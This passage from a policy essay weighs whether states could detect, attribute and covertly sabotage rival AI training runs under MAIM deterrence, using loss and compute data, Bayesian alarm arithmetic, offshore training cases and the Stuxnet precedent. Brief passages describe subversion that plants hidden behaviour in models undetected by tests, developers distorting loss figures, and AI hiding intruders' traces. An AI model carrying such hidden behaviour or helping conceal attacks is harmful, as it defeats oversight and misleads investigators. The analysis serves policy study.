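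Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure which rate to use. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that the delayed research and unused computing power then produced gains at the same time. If so, the fast rate may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of OpenAI's method of measurement. Pachocki, however, thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, which would make even the fast rate too slow.

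A forecaster who predicts the date correctly could still misjudge the model's capability. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The table gives Machine Heart's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

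| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ mainly because of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, and loss measures the model before that stage. A government that had set its red line at a loss of 0.88 would have attacked GPT-4.5 and ignored o3, which was more capable.

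Loss figures are also hard to interpret outside the company that produced them. Anthropic measures loss differently from other companies, so its figures run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026. A spy who stole a single loss figure would also need the history of that company's earlier models to make sense of it.

Developers could also distort the loss figure. Kaplan argues that making loss look worse would hardly hurt a company, since customers don't buy a model for its loss. An engineer could do this by changing the last part of pre-training, without weakening the finished product. A company that expected sabotage once its loss fell below a certain level would have a good reason to try.

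### Why compute is a shifting guide

Compute is easier to estimate from outside because it depends on chips and electricity, but it has become a worse guide to what a model can do. IT Home's *Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that co-founder Sam McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Kaplan adds that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, though it would still need a lot of computing power for experiments.

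California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold in their AI safety laws, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. A regulator could adopt the lower threshold by changing the number and reading more paperwork. But a foreign government watching from outside would have to look for runs that need about 2 megawatts over 90 days, rather than 20 megawatts, and ordinary data centres could easily hide these smaller runs.

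If better methods caused most of the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, a satellite could not have detected the change. If the cause was a backlog of computing power, as gw suggests, an observer counting chips might have had some warning.

Replacing a compute threshold with a loss threshold would slow this drift but not stop it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At equal loss, models scored about 6.9 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each year later they were released. The best open models improved by about 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress (95 percent interval 35 to 75) would have continued under a fixed limit on loss. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a safe loss threshold could become too lenient within a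 year.

### What testing adds

Once a model exists, its developers can test it on tasks. METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks and has reached as much as 27 hours. At that pace, a government relying on six-month-old intelligence would underestimate the task length a rival's models can handle by a factor of about three.

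Those results come from tests with checkable answers, and work inside companies is messier. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 times the figure OpenAI reports from its own use and 41 times Google's. Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on several measures but none on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

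An outsider can run such tests only on models the developer has released or a spy has stolen. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model.

### Arnold's objection to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold described much of this difficulty before these figures existed, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. His main objection is that governments following MAIM would watch computing power, chips and data centres, when progress may come from new algorithms, new architectures or ways of learning more from less data.

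His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The example fits the later evidence well, because DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to a base model it already had. It is good evidence that governments can misjudge a rival's progress. It is weaker evidence that a rival could get far ahead unnoticed, because R1 was catching up with American models and DeepSeek announced it publicly.

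Arnold raises three further problems. A breakthrough might come so fast that a rival's analysts could not identify it in time to act. Development is also spread across many companies, at least a dozen in the United States alone, some with several sites. Finally, the spying that MAIM requires could make conflict more likely. A spy who can find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, and a government that knows it is being watched has reason to publish false information.

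An observer could err in either direction. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was racing for superintelligence. It might also miss a new architecture. Arnold fears that a state in this position would attack first because it would expect its rival to be thinking the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, since frightened governments might consider sabotage anyway, but it does not help an analyst judge whether a particular run is dangerous.

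Their more useful answer is to watch for AI research done without humans, which they call an intelligence recursion and which Hendrycks had already suggested as a trigger. They cite projections that such a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks, too little time to disrupt it. They also say red lines don't have to be precise. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

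Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, so the United States can leave its threshold vague and judge the damage afterwards. The comparison is less reassuring for AI because a government watching for a recursion would have to infer that it had begun. The change is also gradual, as MIRI's author warned. By OpenAI's account, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October.

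### Thresholds that a rival could watch

Another reason MIRI's author gives for moving the red line back to chip factories and large clusters is that AI progress tends to be general. A model trained to be better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and users can later extend its abilities with new software tools. It would therefore be hard to ban one dangerous skill without banning AI progress.

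The thresholds that are easiest to see from outside are also the least closely related to danger:

| Threshold | What a rival government could see | Relation to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factories | A few large, known plants | Very loose; stopping them would also stop harmless uses |
| Large clusters of chips | Most big sites, but not their use | Loose, as strong models can need less compute |
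| Compute in one run | Little without records or inspectors | Loose, and weaker as algorithms improve |
| Pre-training loss | Nothing unless the developer shares it or a spy steals it | Closer, but excludes reinforcement learning |
| Test results | Only those for released or stolen models | Closest, but available late |

Developers could make the later rows more visible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives estimates of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it. The first estimate is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja would need for their red line. But a developer that a rival suspects of racing in secret is the least likely to publish such an estimate.

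### How often an alarm would be true

Even a good indicator can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 50 large clusters hosts the feared kind of run. An indicator, perhaps some combination of power use and chip purchases, flags 90 percent of the clusters with such a run and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

Of 1,000 clusters, 20 would host the run and the indicator would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged cluster is dangerous is therefore

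18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16 percent.

Five out of six attacks based on this indicator would hit a harmless cluster, and two dangerous runs would go undetected. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the analysts would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to below 2 percent.

A second indicator of the same quality would raise the chance to about 62 percent if its errors were independent of the first indicator's errors. That condition is hard to meet because a company building an ordinary cloud service would buy many chips and use a lot of power, which could set off both indicators. The 1 in 50 is also a guess, since nobody knows the real figure. If 1 cluster in 500 hosted the run, fewer than 2 percent of alarms from a single indicator would be true.

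### When the numbers would favour an attack

A government that wanted to weigh the risks could attack only if

p × q × L > C,

where p is the chance that the run is dangerous, q is the chance that the attack prevents the harm, L is the loss it would avoid, and C is the cost of attacking, including any war that follows. With p at 16 percent and q at 50 percent, the loss would have to be about 13 times the cost.

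Believers in superintelligence often put the loss far higher than that. If L is 1,000 times C, the expected benefit of attacking a flagged cluster is about 78 times the cost. But the rule also favours attacking the clusters that were not flagged. Two of those 884 clusters are dangerous, so p is about 0.23 percent and the expected benefit is still slightly more than the cost (0.0023 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1.15). Under this rule, the government would be justified in bombing every large cluster it could find, whether or not it had been flagged.

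Begin reasoned partly this way. He spoke of a second Holocaust and acted on the shortest estimate of Iraq's timetable. When the feared loss is large enough, a better estimate of its probability hardly changes the decision.

One response is to weigh the harm an attack could cause as seriously as the loss it might prevent. If bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country carried a 10 percent chance of a war as bad as the feared outcome, C would be at least 0.1 × L. In the example, p × q is about 0.08, so the rule would forbid the attack however large L was. The rule also compares attacking only with doing nothing, but a government could instead negotiate, demand an inspection or wait for better evidence. Waiting is very useful when most alarms are false, unless the government is about to lose its chance to act.

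### Whether AI leaves any time between too early and too late

Yadlin wrote in his INSS assessment that an attack on a reactor seems illegitimate early on and is no longer possible later. For a training run, the early evidence would be chips, buildings and electricity, which all have innocent explanations. Convincing evidence might come only after the owner had copied the model.

The time in between, if there is any, depends on what makes the model dangerous. If a single copy running on a modest number of chips could do the damage, for instance by helping to design a pathogen, there may be no useful interval. Developers save copies throughout pre-training, so the chance to destroy such a model could pass before anyone had tested the finished version.

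A recursion would be different, because thousands of AI systems doing research would need many chips throughout the work. An attack on those chips could still slow the project after the weights existed. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would take months or years, an attacker would have an interval in which to act that Osirak did not offer. The attacker would still need evidence of what the systems were working on, and would have to persuade other governments that it was dangerous. If Abecassis is right, the interval would be too short to do this. For comparison, Israel's cabinet approved the raid on Osirak more than seven months before it took place.

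Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that developers wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research, so that evaluators can test it first. If the developer told a rival that the model existed, that delay might give the rival enough time to ask questions, but hardly enough to check the answers.

A disaster caused by an earlier model might also give an attack legitimacy. Other governments might then tolerate an attack on the training of that model's successor before anyone had tested the successor. The attacker would have public support in time to act, but it would still be guessing how close the run was to a dangerous capability.

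## Can a training run be attributed to a state?

Iraq bought Osirak under an agreement between two governments, so Israel knew which state owned the reactor. A training run can involve companies and governments in half a dozen countries. The developer designs the model and usually owns the weights. A cloud operator may own the machines, which contain another company's chips. Banks and investors finance the machines, and the host country provides land and power and sets the local law. The government that uses the model may not be the host government.

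For example, Nscale, a British company, rents out 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). The customer is Spring, a Singapore company that the Financial Times identified as a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Australian bank Macquarie acted as agent for the $105 million loan that financed the chips. When Nscale filed to sell shares in New York, its prospectus did not name its biggest customer. The loan agreement, which Nscale had attached to an earlier filing, named Spring, but neither document named ByteDance.

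An analyst with satellite images would have found a British company's data centre in Norway. To connect it to China, the analyst would have needed the loan agreement and then someone who knew who owned Spring. The site's chips are equivalent to roughly 5,200 H100s and could do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is too few for a frontier run, but bigger deals follow the same pattern.

### Training abroad

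Chinese companies rent computers abroad mainly because the United States bars Nvidia from selling them its best chips. By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia, usually in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, as The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports. In August 2026 the Chinese magazine Caijing described "train abroad, run at home" as a common compromise, because inference can run on weaker chips. Most such rentals were legal under American rules at the time, though hiding the real customer behind a shell company could be an offence.

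In the largest known deal, Tencent leased about 100,000 advanced chips in several South-East Asian data centres from the American company Oracle for five years, and planned to use them first to train bigger versions of its Hunyuan models (Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, citing the Financial Times). If each chip only matched an H100, together they could do about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, half the number used to train GPT-6 Astra, but Tencent would have to link the sites to do this in one run.

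Announced deals can also be much larger than the hardware that is running. The w.media article *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* quotes the operator, Aolani, as saying that its hardware was then worth about $100 million.

Outsiders may disagree about where a company trained a model even after its release. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026).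 At the usual eight chips each, 32 servers would probably have been too few to train K3. American intelligence agencies may know more than Kratsios said, but a government that bombed a data centre in Thailand based on the public evidence could have attacked the wrong country.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department adopted a rule that attributes computing according to where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100s, which is far less than a frontier run needs. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

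The rule had effects within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia (The Information, *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*), and Nscale must ask Washington for permission to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland (Faisal, 2026, *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*). The location of a company's headquarters is a reasonable basis for an export licence, which a government can correct later, but a poor one for an air strike, because it does not show whether the Chinese government had anything to do with the run.

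### A run in someone else's country

Suppose a company from state A trains a model in state B, on machines owned by a company from state C. State D thinks the model will threaten it and bombs the data centre.

D's quarrel is with A, or perhaps only with A's company, but its bombs fall on B.

| State | Connection with the run | What it loses | Its strongest legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its company is training the model | Time, and the model if no copy survives | Compensation for its company |
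| B | The data centre stands on its soil | Buildings, power supplies, perhaps lives | It is the victim of force and may defend itself if the attack is serious enough |
| C | Its company owns the machines | Expensive hardware, perhaps staff | Compensation for its company |

B can also ask its allies to help defend it. A and C would find it harder to claim that D had attacked them. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on an American-owned tanker sailing under another country's flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. B probably has a stronger claim, because the data centre is on its own land.

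Governments largely treated Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres as attacks on the countries that hosted them. The Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking its neighbours. France did not retaliate for the French engineer killed in the 1981 raid.

Legal claims do not determine which states would fight. The United States and the UAE plan a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). An attack there would be an attack on the UAE, but if it destroyed American companies' chips and killed their staff, American leaders would be unlikely to leave the response to the UAE.

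D may be able to stop the run without bombing anything. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition* that a host country does not automatically control the models that foreigners train there, but it can regulate and inspect the companies that train them. D could ask B to inspect the site, or ask C to make its company cut off the customer. The United States could stop Tencent's run by giving Oracle an order, but China would have no such option against an American run in Abu Dhabi. A Chinese company that trains abroad is therefore easier to stop without force, which weakens any American claim that force was necessary.

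### When a company acts for a state

The usual rules for attributing conduct to a state come from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which published articles on state responsibility in 2001. No treaty has adopted the articles, but courts treat many of them as binding custom.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and ministries. It is also responsible for a company's conduct when the company exercises governmental powers the law has given it, such as running a prison. It is not normally responsible for the conduct of other companies, but Article 8 makes an exception when a company acts "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of", the state. A state can also become responsible if it later adopts a company's conduct as its own.

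If a defence ministry ordered a developer to train a model for breaking into power grids, that would be an instruction. If officials chose the project's goals and supervised the work, that would probably be direction or control. Funding alone is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for all their abuses, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. A war crimes tribunal later accepted a looser test, "overall control", but for organised armed groups. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company.

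Under these rules, subsidies, cheap electricity or a government shareholding would not make a company's training run attributable to a state. D would need evidence that officials were using their influence to direct that run.

Even that evidence would not justify an attack. A state is responsible only for conduct that breaks an obligation, and no treaty bans training a model. If a state does break an obligation, countermeasures cannot include the use of force, so D would still have to make a case for self-defence.

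The rules are also designed to assign blame for past acts, but D's intelligence agency wants to know who will control the model next year. A government that had nothing to do with the training could still take the model once it was finished.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest evidence that a leading developer can defy its own government is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic sold its Claude models for national security work, but its contracts barred their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such terms. Officials also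 threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use the software without the company's agreement (Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026)).

Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks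 the full court will probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

A rival would find it hard to argue that the Pentagon controlled Anthropic, because the Pentagon could not get the company to accept a contract term. But the disagreement was narrow, since Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security uses except the two in dispute. American forces reportedly used its tools in the war with Iran, so a Chinese or Iranian analyst could reasonably conclude that the company was helping the American military, even though the military was not running the company.

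### China and its AI companies

China's government has more power over its companies than the US government has over its own. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake and a board seat in one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries. Huawei, a company the government favours, has stationed engineers at the headquarters of DeepSeek, which trains its models in China. No Chinese developer appears to have fought its government in court as Anthropic has.

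There is also evidence that Chinese developers follow their own interests. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot got around China's import controls as well as America's export controls to obtain Nvidia chips. If so, the company broke its own government's rules to train its flagship model. Tencent and ByteDance chose American chips abroad while Beijing was promoting Chinese ones. After Kratsios accused Moonshot, a Foreign Ministry spokesman objected to turning technology and trade into political tools, an objection that a government might make on behalf of any large exporter.

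The two countries seem to differ mostly in how easily a company can refuse. The power to give orders does not by itself meet the legal test, and none of this evidence shows that Beijing directed a particular training run.

### What the model is for

Begin could cite Saddam's own statements about an Arab atomic weapon, and the Iraqi government, which owned the reactor, considered itself at war with Israel. A commercial AI model belongs to a company, so an attacker would have to establish both why the company trained it and how the state intended to use it.

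A company usually trains a model to make money. Tencent's executives said that after training Hunyuan they would use the rented chips to run it, and might later rent them out through Tencent's cloud. A model that helps a programmer fix a security flaw can also help a hacker exploit one, so even a full description of the training would reveal little about what the owner wanted the model for.

As with Iraq, purchases may be better evidence than speeches. An analyst could look for military funding, classified training data, or a large model that its developer had no plans to sell. Most of this evidence would be in contracts and payrolls, which satellites cannot observe. Renting the computers abroad is only weak evidence against a military purpose. A government would be unlikely to develop a secret weapon on computers that a foreign company could switch off, but the developer can send the weights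 home after training.

Nor does the Chinese state's intention seem settled. Stokes, in his report for CNAS, calls its approach to AGI a "messy and still-developing mix".

### If the state can take the model

Supporters of an attack can reply that none of this matters much. Whoever trains the model, the government can seize it once it is valuable enough. The point is a serious one, because a government that believed a model would decide a war would probably not let a contract stop it. To justify an attack on these grounds, D would need evidence that:

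- A's government has the legal power to take the model, or would ignore the law
- the weights and enough chips to run them are within its reach
- it can keep the model working, with or without the developer's staff
- it intends to use the model against D.

The first is uncertain even in the United States. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. The Pentagon ended up banning Claude instead of seizing it, but this is only weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis, since in February it could still turn to other suppliers.

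The second is easier to show, at least for the weights, which a company can send to its home country overnight. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, China hosted about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, so it could run a seized model, though on a smaller scale than the United States could. They also note that a model needs frequent updates to stay competitive. A seized model would become less competitive if the developer's engineers refused to help, but perhaps not before the government had used it.

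The last is the hardest, and a government's power to seize a developer does not help settle it. Almost every government can take over a company on its territory in an emergency. If that power were enough, D could treat almost any developer in the world as an arm of the state. The same reasoning would apply to B, whose police could seize the data centre's machines and any weights stored on them.

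## Can sabotage of a training run be traced to its author?

Begin's public claim of the 1981 raid made it a warning to other hostile states. If Israel had stayed silent, other governments would have seen a wrecked reactor and argued about who did it, but there would have been no Begin Doctrine. A state that secretly damages a rival's training run gives up that warning, and the rival may not realise that anyone has attacked it.

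### How long Stuxnet passed for ordinary failure

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, is the best-known case of covert sabotage against a nuclear programme. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges, its highest number until then. Within about three months Iran had removed roughly 1,000 of them, according to an analysis of the IAEA's quarterly reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Up to 10 percent of the centrifuges normally broke each year, or about 220 every three months, so Iran was losing them at four or five times the normal rate.

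The IAEA's cameras showed workers replacing centrifuges unusually fast, but Iran did not have to tell the inspectors why. Later estimates put the number replaced at 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months (Zetter, 2011).

By then the sabotage had been going on for about two years. Symantec, an American security company, later found an early version of Stuxnet that had operated between 2007 and 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that this version could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

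Researchers discovered Stuxnet in July 2010, on computers outside Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Four months later, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) were still asking in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether it explained a "mysterious halt" to enrichment there. In December their institute also considered bad manufacturing as a cause. Bad manufacturing would not explain why the centrifuges had taken so long to fail, but the institute still said only that Stuxnet could have been the cause.

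### How investigators traced it

Investigators identified Stuxnet's target before they had much evidence about its author. It had infected far more computers in Iran than elsewhere. Its code also contained a motor speed of 1,064 cycles a second, which a government official had given the institute in 2008 as the standard speed of Iran's centrifuges. The IAEA's records then showed when the centrifuges had disappeared.

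Much of this evidence would be missing after an attack on a training run. Stuxnet spread, so researchers in several countries could study copies of it. If malware written for one company's computers never left them, only that company could examine it. Data centres also have no international inspectors to count broken chips.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought* reported in 2013 that the United States and Israel were commonly believed to have developed Stuxnet. Unnamed officials described the operation to the New York Times in 2012, but neither government appears to have formally acknowledged it.

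Iran was also reluctant to publicise the damage. On 23 November 2010 its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus but that Iran had stopped it before it did harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, describes even that admission as unusual for such a secretive government. Playing down the damage may have spared Iran's leaders a public demand for revenge.

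In February 2011, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the institute wrote that the attack had "rattled the Iranians, who were unlikely to know what caused the breakage". The attack had slowed the plant's expansion but not the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. Stuxnet could not have worked as a warning while Iran thought its centrifuges were breaking by themselves.

A more recent discovery is closer to the AI case. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, a tool used in 2005 to make scientific software give wrong answers. SecurityWeek reports that the tool's name appeared in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and says its target was Iran. Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's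 nuclear program*, is more cautious about its purpose. A public analysis took about 20 years to appear, and even then the evidence about the author was indirect. In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security firm Antiy treated SentinelOne's publication as a hostile act in itself.

### How often training runs fail anyway

Iran at least knew roughly how many centrifuges should break in a year. Training runs fail far more often, and the pattern keeps changing.

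*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that over 54 days of a Llama 3 training run, on up to 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused 78 percent of these stops. Software handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

Bigger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster with 100,000 network links. If each link lasts five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, one of them will fail every

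43,800 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours,

or 26 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 30 minutes for all failures in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Meta's newer estimate for that size is one failure every 18 minutes, from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). This may be pessimistic, because the team measured 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that rate would mean one failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips. Even then, a 90-day run would fail about 2,600 times, so a few deliberate failures would not stand out by number alone.

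An unusual pattern of failures would not prove much either, because the mix of causes can change a lot from one run to the next. Faulty processors were the most common cause in the Llama 3 run, at 30 percent, but caused only 7 percent of failures in the newer run, where memory faults were the most common. Another kind of hardware fault rose from a negligible share to 18 percent, partly because of a bug in the storage drives.

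Most failures leave an error message that points to the cause, but a sizeable minority do not. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three months, ByteDance's system identified 38,236 failures with clear signs and 5,948 without them. The same symptom can also have different causes. Of 62 memory errors in large runs over one month, 21 came from hardware or other infrastructure and 41 from the engineers' code.

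The hardest failures to investigate are silent ones, in which a chip makes an arithmetic mistake without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while Google was training Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors, some of them silent, to seven machines, and some of those investigations took days. A worn-out chip can therefore cause errors similar to the ones deliberately introduced with Fast16.

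### When the model disappoints

A run can also finish normally but produce a weaker model than its developers expected. The cause may be the wrong data, a poor design, bad luck or sabotage. How likely sabotage seems to the developers depends heavily on what they believed beforehand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of untouched runs disappoint and 80 percent of sabotaged ones do. If the developers thought there was a 1 percent chance of sabotage before the run, a disappointing result should raise it to

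(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4 percent.

If they began at 20 percent, perhaps because a rival had been threatening sabotage, the same result should raise their estimate to 50 percent. This is a problem for MAIM, because the more seriously governments take each other's threats, the more an ordinary failure will look like an attack.

### What an investigation could establish

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which plants hidden behaviour in it. They think sabotage is fairly easy to detect, because developers test their models throughout training and save copies to compare. Direct tampering with the weights would leave clear traces. A hidden behaviour is much harder to find because it may never appear in a test.

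This is more reassuring about noticing that a model has got worse than about finding out why. Banerjee and Aarne warn that training never gives exactly the same result twice, so auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They also leave out attacks on the training infrastructure, although they consider these quite plausible in an AI arms race. Those attacks would be the hardest to distinguish from the ordinary failures that Meta and ByteDance describe.

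Developers have better diagnostic tools than Iran had. Meta's engineers tested their tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. They also built a version of training that repeats exactly on a single machine, so they can compare results to find machines that make errors. After finding the faulty machine with these tools, investigators would still have to establish whether a person caused the fault and who that person worked for.

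### Naming the attacker

Investigators can often identify the people behind a cyber operation. In October 2026, Symantec's *Swallowtail* attributed a break-in at a naval shipbuilder, which lasted at least two months, to a Russian espionage group that other companies also track. Such a group leaves evidence in many places over the years, and investigators can compare a new attack with it. A team that a government assembled for one attack on one training run might have no such history.

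Some of the usual clues are also becoming less reliable. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reports that someone has reconstructed Stuxnet's source code, possibly with the help of AI, and posted it online. Anyone can now reuse it, so a resemblance to Stuxnet is weak evidence of who wrote new malware. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to imitate another country's coding style and habits, which would make it easier to frame that country.

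*How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes a small example of AI removing traces of the people behind an attack. The intruders' commands were full of typing mistakes one day and free of them the next, apparently because a model had started writing them. Some of the new commands included comments that read like a model's reasoning, so AI can also leave traces of its own. If the intruders used a commercial model, its provider may also have records.

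Intelligence agencies have sources that private companies lack, such as spies and intercepted messages. An agency might know within days who was responsible but be unable to prove it publicly without exposing those sources.

### Deniability or deterrence

Covert sabotage puts less pressure on the victim to retaliate. Israel relied on this in 2007, when it stayed silent about bombing a reactor in Syria. But an attack can deter a rival only if the rival knows who attacked it and why.

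| What the victim learns | Pressure to retaliate | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the run seems to have failed by itself | None | None |
| Someone sabotaged the run, but not who | Some, perhaps against the wrong state | Weak |
| Who did it and why, in private | Moderate, since its leaders can stay silent | Strong for the victim, none for others |
| Who did it and why, in public | Strong | Strong for everyone |

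Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that training is unpredictable, which helps hide covert attacks and limits the diplomatic fallout. They also write that each side's readiness to sabotage the other "must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack. Governments can do both by announcing that they are willing to sabotage dangerous projects but never admitting to a particular case. Covert sabotage, one of the measures on MAIM's ladder, can then slow a rival, but a victim that cannot tell an attack from a bad chip learns nothing from it about where the limit is.

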